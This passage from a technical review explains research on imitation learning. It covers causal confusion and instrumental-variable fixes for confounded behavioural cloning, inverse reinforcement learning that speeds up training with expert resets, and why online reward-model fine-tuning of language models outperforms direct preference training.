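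The reward-moment game doesn't avoid these problems if the learner practises in a simulator without wind, even though it compares whole episodes. In that simulator, the expert's policy would bring the aircraft to its line and keep it there, so the variance of s would be 0, while in the recordings it is 4. The expert's own policy would fail to match the expert's recorded moments, and the game would favour a policy that makes the aircraft wobble. A simulator that reproduced the wind would remove this obstacle.

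### The dispute over causal confusion

Researchers had already blamed causal mistakes for the failures of cloning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so a cloned policy may learn to brake only when the light is on. If the dashboard is masked, the same network learns to brake for pedestrians.

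They reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the state in simple control tasks and Atari games. The resulting policies predicted held-out expert actions with almost no error, but they needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never did. They also cite driving experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which a policy that saw the car's past path predicted the expert better than one that didn't, but drove 145 units of distance instead of 269 and had nearly twice as many collisions. To remedy this, they train one network on many possible subsets of the inputs, then use expert queries or trial runs with a reward to find the subset that causes the expert's actions.

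In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury, Bagnell and colleagues reply that these examples are not confounded, because the learner can observe the supposed confounder, the previous state and action. With unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, including a lit brake light while the driver is not braking, cloning would learn the right policy. They attribute the failures to limited data or a limited policy class, together with *covariate shift*, the difference between the states in the recordings and those the learner reaches. They concede that an unrecorded confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data.

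Swamy and colleagues side with Spencer and colleagues, and their noise model includes the missing confounder. In the wind example, cloning learns −0.25 even when the recordings cover every state. The distinction matters in practice because broader data can fix the brake-light problem but not the wind problem. De Haan and colleagues were still right about the symptom, and other researchers have kept working on it with all the variables observed. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on policies that copy the previous action and offers a remedy that needs no practice in the environment. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the starting state to find misleading inputs and mask them.

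### Contexts that only the expert sees

Policies that repeat their own last action also appear when the expert knows something the learner doesn't. For example, a human driver may stop at a sign that the car's sensors miss. Giving the learner the history of states and actions might let it infer the sign after a few moments from the other cars slowing down, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) show in a companion paper, *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, that adding this history can make cloning worse.

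Their simplest test has five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which and usually pulls it, while the learner sees only unreliable feedback after each pull. A learner trained by behavioural cloning treats its own past pulls as if the expert had made them, and so as evidence about the correct lever. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and the feedback 80% of the time. The learner's first pull is a guess, but once it treats that pull as the expert's, it considers that lever 36 times as likely to be correct as any other. Negative feedback divides these odds by only 4, so the learner still favours its guess over each other lever by 9 to 1, and each further pull of the same lever strengthens the belief.

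In the experiments, such learners often repeated their first choice for all 2,000 steps and so succeeded in only one episode in five. Small changes in the reliability of the expert or the feedback could switch them between success and failure. Learners that did not treat their own pulls as evidence matched the expert whenever the feedback was at all informative.

The theory extends the moment-matching games to policies with memory. If the history eventually reveals the context and early mistakes are recoverable, learners that act in the environment during training can match the expert's average reward over a long enough episode. The bound for offline learners adds up every early error, and the paper constructs problems where this is unavoidable. On versions of HalfCheetah and Ant with a target speed that only the expert knew from the start, adding five steps of history lowered the reward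 of policies trained by behavioural cloning but not of those trained by DAgger.

The previous-state instrument doesn't work here because a context that lasts the whole episode influences every state. A gust of wind is temporary, so some earlier state is independent of it.

### Longer noise and mixed causes

Real recordings may contain both problems. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) model an airline whose staff know about seasonal demand but not fluctuating costs, and whose dataset records neither. Their algorithm, DML-IL, assumes that disturbances k steps apart are independent, so it uses the history up to k steps ago as the instrument. It learns to generate the most recent k steps from that history, then trains a policy with memory on the generated sequences. Both this paper and *Learning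 Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treat the 2022 noise model as the special case with k = 2 and no context.

The bound is T²(cκε + 2δ), where δ measures how much of the context can't be inferred from the history. It is still quadratic in T and reduces to the 2022 bound when δ is 0. With 40 trajectories, DML-IL scored higher than ResiduIL and cloning on ticket pricing and three simulated robots. ResiduIL filtered out much of the noise but couldn't infer the context, while cloning failed with or without a history. As k rose to 20, DML-IL's advantage on ticket pricing almost disappeared.

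The user has to supply k. When the true value was 10, Shao and colleagues also ran DML-IL with smaller values. Rewards are scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and the expert without noise scores 1.

| Assumed k | HalfCheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A value that is too large weakens the instrument but keeps it valid. They also tried replacing their two-stage method with DeepGMM, another adversarial solver, but it failed to learn a good policy for Ant. They attribute this to the instability of training two networks against each other, a risk that ResiduIL shares.

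Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, try to find the right instrument from the data. When they let each disturbance affect three actions instead of two, DoubIL and ResiduIL performed markedly worse, as expected with an invalid instrument. Their method, C2L, tries earlier and earlier states as instruments, starting with the previous one. For each candidate, it fits a policy whose errors average zero given that state, then tests whether the errors are fully independent of the state. It accepts the first candidate that passes.

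The test cannot work when all relationships are linear and all noise is Gaussian. In the three-action version of the wind example with Gaussian gusts, the wrong slope of −0.34 leaves errors uncorrelated with the previous state, which for Gaussian variables means they are independent of it. Zeng and colleagues prove that the test can identify valid instruments under other conditions, such as linear relationships with some non-Gaussian noise. In their simulations, with disturbances lasting three to seven steps, it eventually chose correctly more than 80% of the time for every noise distribution they tried, and about 90% of the time on HalfCheetah and Ant. The resulting policies beat cloning, DoubIL and ResiduIL. DoubIL and ResiduIL were using the wrong state as their instrument, and C2L reuses their training methods almost unchanged, so the comparison with them mainly measures the value of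 choosing the right instrument.

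## Inverse reinforcement learning without solving a full reinforcement learning problem each round (2023)

The reward game in the 2021 paper keeps errors from compounding if the learner finds a policy that does well in the game, but finding one can take a lot of practice. In the usual forms of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner must solve a new reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward, which may require exploring the whole environment. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this turns the fairly easy problem of copying an expert into a series of harder ones. They propose the *expert reset*, which starts a training episode in a state from a demonstration instead of at the beginning of the task.

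### Searching a tree

Suppose a learner moves down a tree, choosing one of |A| branches at each of T steps, and the expert always takes the leftmost branch. Each candidate reward gives 1 point at a single leaf and nothing elsewhere. A learner that starts at the top can't tell whether it is on the right path until it reaches the rewarded leaf, so it may have to try all |A|^T leaves. With four branches per step, there are about 10¹² leaves at T = 20 and 10³⁰ at T = 50. Swamy and colleagues use this tree to prove that ordinary IRL can need on the order of |A|^T interactions, or steps in the environment, to get within half a point of the expert.

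Expert resets remove this search. Suppose the reward is at the expert's leaf and the learner starts at the expert's last decision, just above the leaves. The learner tries each of the four branches once and finds that the leftmost one gives the reward. If it then starts one level higher, it only has to find the branch that leads to the position it has just learned to handle. At T = 20, this takes 80 tries, four at each of the 20 levels.

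Behavioral cloning would solve the same task from one demonstration, without interacting with the environment. The tree example shows how much effort IRL can waste, but other examples are needed to show why IRL is useful.

### Three ways to use expert states

**MMDP** (Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming) learns a separate policy for each step of the episode, beginning with the last. For step t, it works as follows:

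1. Place the learner in a state that the expert visited at step t.
2. Take a random action there, then follow the policies already learned for the later steps until the episode ends.
3. After many repetitions, pick the policy for step t that does best against a discriminator. The discriminator looks for the candidate reward with the largest gap between the expert's action and the learner's, counted to the end of the episode.
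4. Move back to step t − 1.

**NRMM** (No-Regret Moment Matching) learns a single policy for all steps, which suits long tasks better. In each round, it starts the learner in an expert state from a randomly chosen step, has it take a random action, and then has it follow the current policy to the end of the episode. The discriminator picks the candidate reward on which the current policy and the expert differ most over whole episodes. NRMM scores each random action by the total of that reward over the rest of the episode. It then uses a no-regret algorithm to update the policy on the scores from all rounds so far.

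**FILTER** (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets) starts each episode from an expert state with probability α, and otherwise starts it where the task normally begins. Setting α to 1 gives NRMM, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary IRL.

### What resets save and what they cost

Each iteration of MMDP or NRMM needs at most on the order of

ln(|Π||F|/δ) × T³|A|²/ε²

interactions to bring its training error down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |Π| and |F| are the numbers of policies and candidate rewards. The main factor comes from a standard sampling argument. A candidate reward can add up to T over an episode, and working out a policy's score from random actions stretches that range by a factor of up to |A|. Estimating the average of a quantity with range T|A| to within ε takes about (T|A|/ε)² episodes, each of up to T steps.

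The drawback is a weaker guarantee about the final policy. Because the learner starts practicing only from expert states, its errors can still compound. Its gap to the expert can be as large as T² times the average training error, and CLIFF shows that no better bound holds in general.

To guarantee a gap of at most 0.5, the training error must therefore be no more than 0.5/T². The four-branch tree has 4^T policies and as many candidate rewards, so the logarithm is about 2T ln 4. Ignoring constants, the bound over MMDP's T iterations is about 10¹⁴ interactions at T = 20, a hundred times the number of leaves. At T = 50 it is about 3 × 10¹⁷, compared with 10³⁰ leaves, so the guarantee is useful only for long tasks. The bound far exceeds the 80 tries that are enough in the tree because it has to cover every problem of this size.

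FILTER's bound is the smaller of T² times the training error from expert states and T times the training error from normal starts, so only one of these errors needs to be low. But FILTER trains on a mixture of expert states and normal starts, and Swamy and colleagues could not prove that doing well on the mixture keeps either error low.

### Leaving room for a mistake

Cloning has the same worst case as MMDP and needs no practice, but an environment called DANTE shows how MMDP can do better. DANTE has three rows, and at each step the learner moves up, moves down or stays put. The learner earns a point for each step in either of the top two rows. The expert always stays in the middle row.

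Suppose T = 100. The policies for step 3 onwards go straight, but the policy for step 2 moves down by mistake one time in ten. Cloning copies the expert at step 1 and goes straight, so one time in ten it loses the remaining 99 points, or 9.9 on average. MMDP tries each first action together with the later policies, including the faulty one. It learns to move up first, which leaves room for the mistake, so it loses nothing.

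This works only if the candidate rewards are the same in the top and centre rows. If one of them gave reward only in the centre row, moving up would lose far more reward under that candidate than the occasional slip. MMDP also has no such advantage where there is no safe side to move to, as on a cliff.

### Why matching the expert is enough

In dual versions of these algorithms, the discriminator uses the no-regret method, and the learner should respond to each candidate reward with the best possible policy. Expert resets seem to rule this out, because they help the learner find only policies that visit mostly the same states as the expert. Suppose the task is driving and the discriminator rewards speed. The expert scores 80, the learner scores 70, and a reckless driver could score 100 on a route the expert never takes. A learner that always starts from the expert's states may never find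 that route.

In an earlier draft, Swamy and colleagues concluded that the dual versions would not work. The final paper corrects this, because the learner only needs to score about 80, not 100. Suppose that in each round the learner comes within 1 point of the expert on the reward the discriminator picks, and that the discriminator's average regret is 0.5 points. Then, on every candidate reward, the learner trails the expert by at most 1.5 points on average over all the rounds. The true reward is one of the candidates, so a random choice among the learner's policies is at most 1.5 points behind the expert on average.

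*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the requirement further. The learner needs to do as well as the expert only on average over the rounds, and any reinforcement learning method that achieves this works, with or without resets.

### Tests on walking robots and mazes

Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER on three simulated walking robots and on two large mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross. They left out MMDP because it would need a separate policy for each step, and these tasks can last 1,000 steps. For the walking tasks, every learner received 25 demonstrations. Cloning matches the expert with that many, so the researchers made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. The demonstrations did not include these random actions.

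Over ten runs per task, FILTER did better than cloning and an improved version of GAIL on four of the five tasks, and it needed much less practice than GAIL to find a strong policy. The best reset rate was α = 0.5 for walking and α = 1 for the mazes. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a walking robot must practise getting up to speed before it can match the expert's gait, while in a maze exploration is the hard part.

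Their count of practice steps leaves out the extra episodes used to train the discriminator, four for every 5,000 steps, but the GAIL baseline needed these too. The maze results call for more caution because FILTER and the GAIL baseline also trained directly on the expert's recorded actions. When Ren and colleagues ran FILTER in a large maze without this help, it scored zero. Resets may explain FILTER's lead over the baseline, but they were not enough on their own to solve the large maze.

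### Practising without resets

Most simulators can place a robot in any state, but a real robot can't start an episode halfway through a backflip. Ren and colleagues offer two algorithms that don't require such resets in the real world. HyPE estimates the value of actions from both the expert's recorded steps and the learner's own, so the learner has examples of good states without having to find them. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) describes a similar method, which also uses the expert's next action to improve the value estimates. HyPER learns a model of the environment from the expert's and learner's data and resets the learner to expert states inside that model.

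On simulated walking robots, with 64 demonstrations and random disturbances, both algorithms learned faster than FILTER. HyPER had only 150,000 steps of practice, while the others had a million. In the large maze, HyPE did worse than cloning unless it had resets in the environment. HyPER didn't need resets to beat cloning, and it matched cloning with about a tenth of the practice that HyPE needed with resets. But HyPER depends on an accurate model, and Swamy reports that its performance dropped when it had only five demonstrations.

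Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, use a learned model both during training and while the robot is acting. SAILOR controls a robot arm from camera images. A cloned policy proposes the next eight actions, and SAILOR samples many small corrections to this plan. It uses the learned model to predict the states each corrected plan would lead to, then scores those states with a reward model trained with the 2021 paper's moment-matching loss. It carries out the first action of the best plan, then plans again. From time to time, it retrains the cloned policy on the corrected actions.

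On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, SAILOR succeeded more often than cloning from the same demonstrations. Cloning still did worse when given five to ten times as many, and its results levelled off after about 100 demonstrations. An IRL method without a world model also did worse than SAILOR, even with five times as much practice. SAILOR had the advantage over cloning of practising in the environment and doing more computation before each action. Still, the results suggest that a robot's own practice can replace many demonstrations that a person would otherwise have to record. These results all come from simulators, although Swamy writes that the same family of techniques has helped prevent errors in dexterous manipulation on real robots.

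### When the learner can't do what the expert does

The 2023 analysis assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues drop this assumption in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025). A robot may have weaker joints than the person it copies, or see less, so the states the expert visited can be poor places for it to practise. For example, it might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to get there. It might also bring a peg to a hole, as the expert did, but lack the sense of touch to insert it.

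No method can be efficient on every problem of this kind. Drawing on earlier work by Jia and colleagues, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that even a learner that can question the expert and observe the true reward may need about as many queries as there are policies in its class, and there can be 2^T policies.

They then give a condition under which expert resets still work. It is based on the *completeness error*, which measures how far the best improvement within the learner's class of policies falls short of the best improvement that any action could make. This shortfall is averaged over the expert's states, and the error is the largest average over all current policies and candidate rewards. The learner's gap is at most T times this error, plus terms that shrink with more training. An episode in this analysis earns at most T points, so the bound is informative only when the completeness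 error is below 1. The condition also does not capture whether a policy can recover from a mistake.

Their algorithm, GUITAR, can reset the learner to states from recordings other than the expert's, such as those of a less skilled robot with the same body. The most useful recordings cover the states that the learner's own best policy would visit. In one maze, a barrier blocked the learner from taking the expert's route. Of the methods that let the learner practice in the environment, only GUITAR solved the maze, while FILTER trained on states the learner could not reach. GUITAR also sped up learning when the learner's limbs differed from the expert's, so that it was physically impossible to reset the learner to the expert's states. In these tests, however, the extra recordings came from the best policy available to the learner, which nobody would normally have before training.

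### Learning a simple reward first

In 2023, Swamy and colleagues gave another reason to prefer IRL. IRL considers only policies that are optimal or nearly optimal for some candidate reward, and these may be a small fraction of all policies. In a maze, for example, a reward only has to mark the goal, while a policy has to give a direction for every cell.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, apply this argument to fine-tuning language models. The action is now the next word or part of a word, and the data are pairs of answers with the preferred one labeled. A developer can train the model directly on these preferences, for instance with a method called DPO, or train a reward model on them and use it to score new answers that the language model generates. The second, *online* route usually works better, which is puzzling because neither the reward model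 nor the new answers add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, both routes lead to the same policy if the reward models and the policies can express the same set of rewards.

In their experiments on summarization, the online route still won by 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the judge. Both routes used the same starting model, preference data and optimizer. For the online route, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each text, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. Nearly tripling the number of texts in the online stage hardly improved the results, which counts against the explanation that the online route won because extra samples make the optimization easier.

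Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that it is easier to tell whether a summary is good than to write a good one. If networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, limited data will produce a better reward model than policy. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for a simple reward model. In line with this, a reward model much smaller than the language model was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as a reward model of the language model's size.

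If the explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. They tested this with two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and the advantage fell to about one percentage point at most. They also tested it with ROUGE-L, a score that measures overlap with a reference summary. Predicting that score requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Online training did not improve the score. Two-word summaries may also leave less room for any method to improve, but that is a weaker objection to the ROUGE-L result, because more direct training still raised that score slightly.

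The theory also predicts that the advantage will vanish with enough preference data. In their experiments, the advantage stayed roughly constant across dataset sizes, which they attribute to even the full dataset being too small. They cite 2025 studies by Chu and colleagues and by Setlur and colleagues that found similar benefits from reinforcement learning in reasoning tasks. But they accept that another cause probably contributes, since Song and colleagues showed in 2024 that direct methods need preference data that cover more of the possible answers.

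The argument also requires a reward model that can fit the raters' combined preferences, but no reward model can if those preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. For such cases Swamy proposes self-play, in which the model being trained learns from comparisons among its own answers until no alternative would beat it more than half the time.
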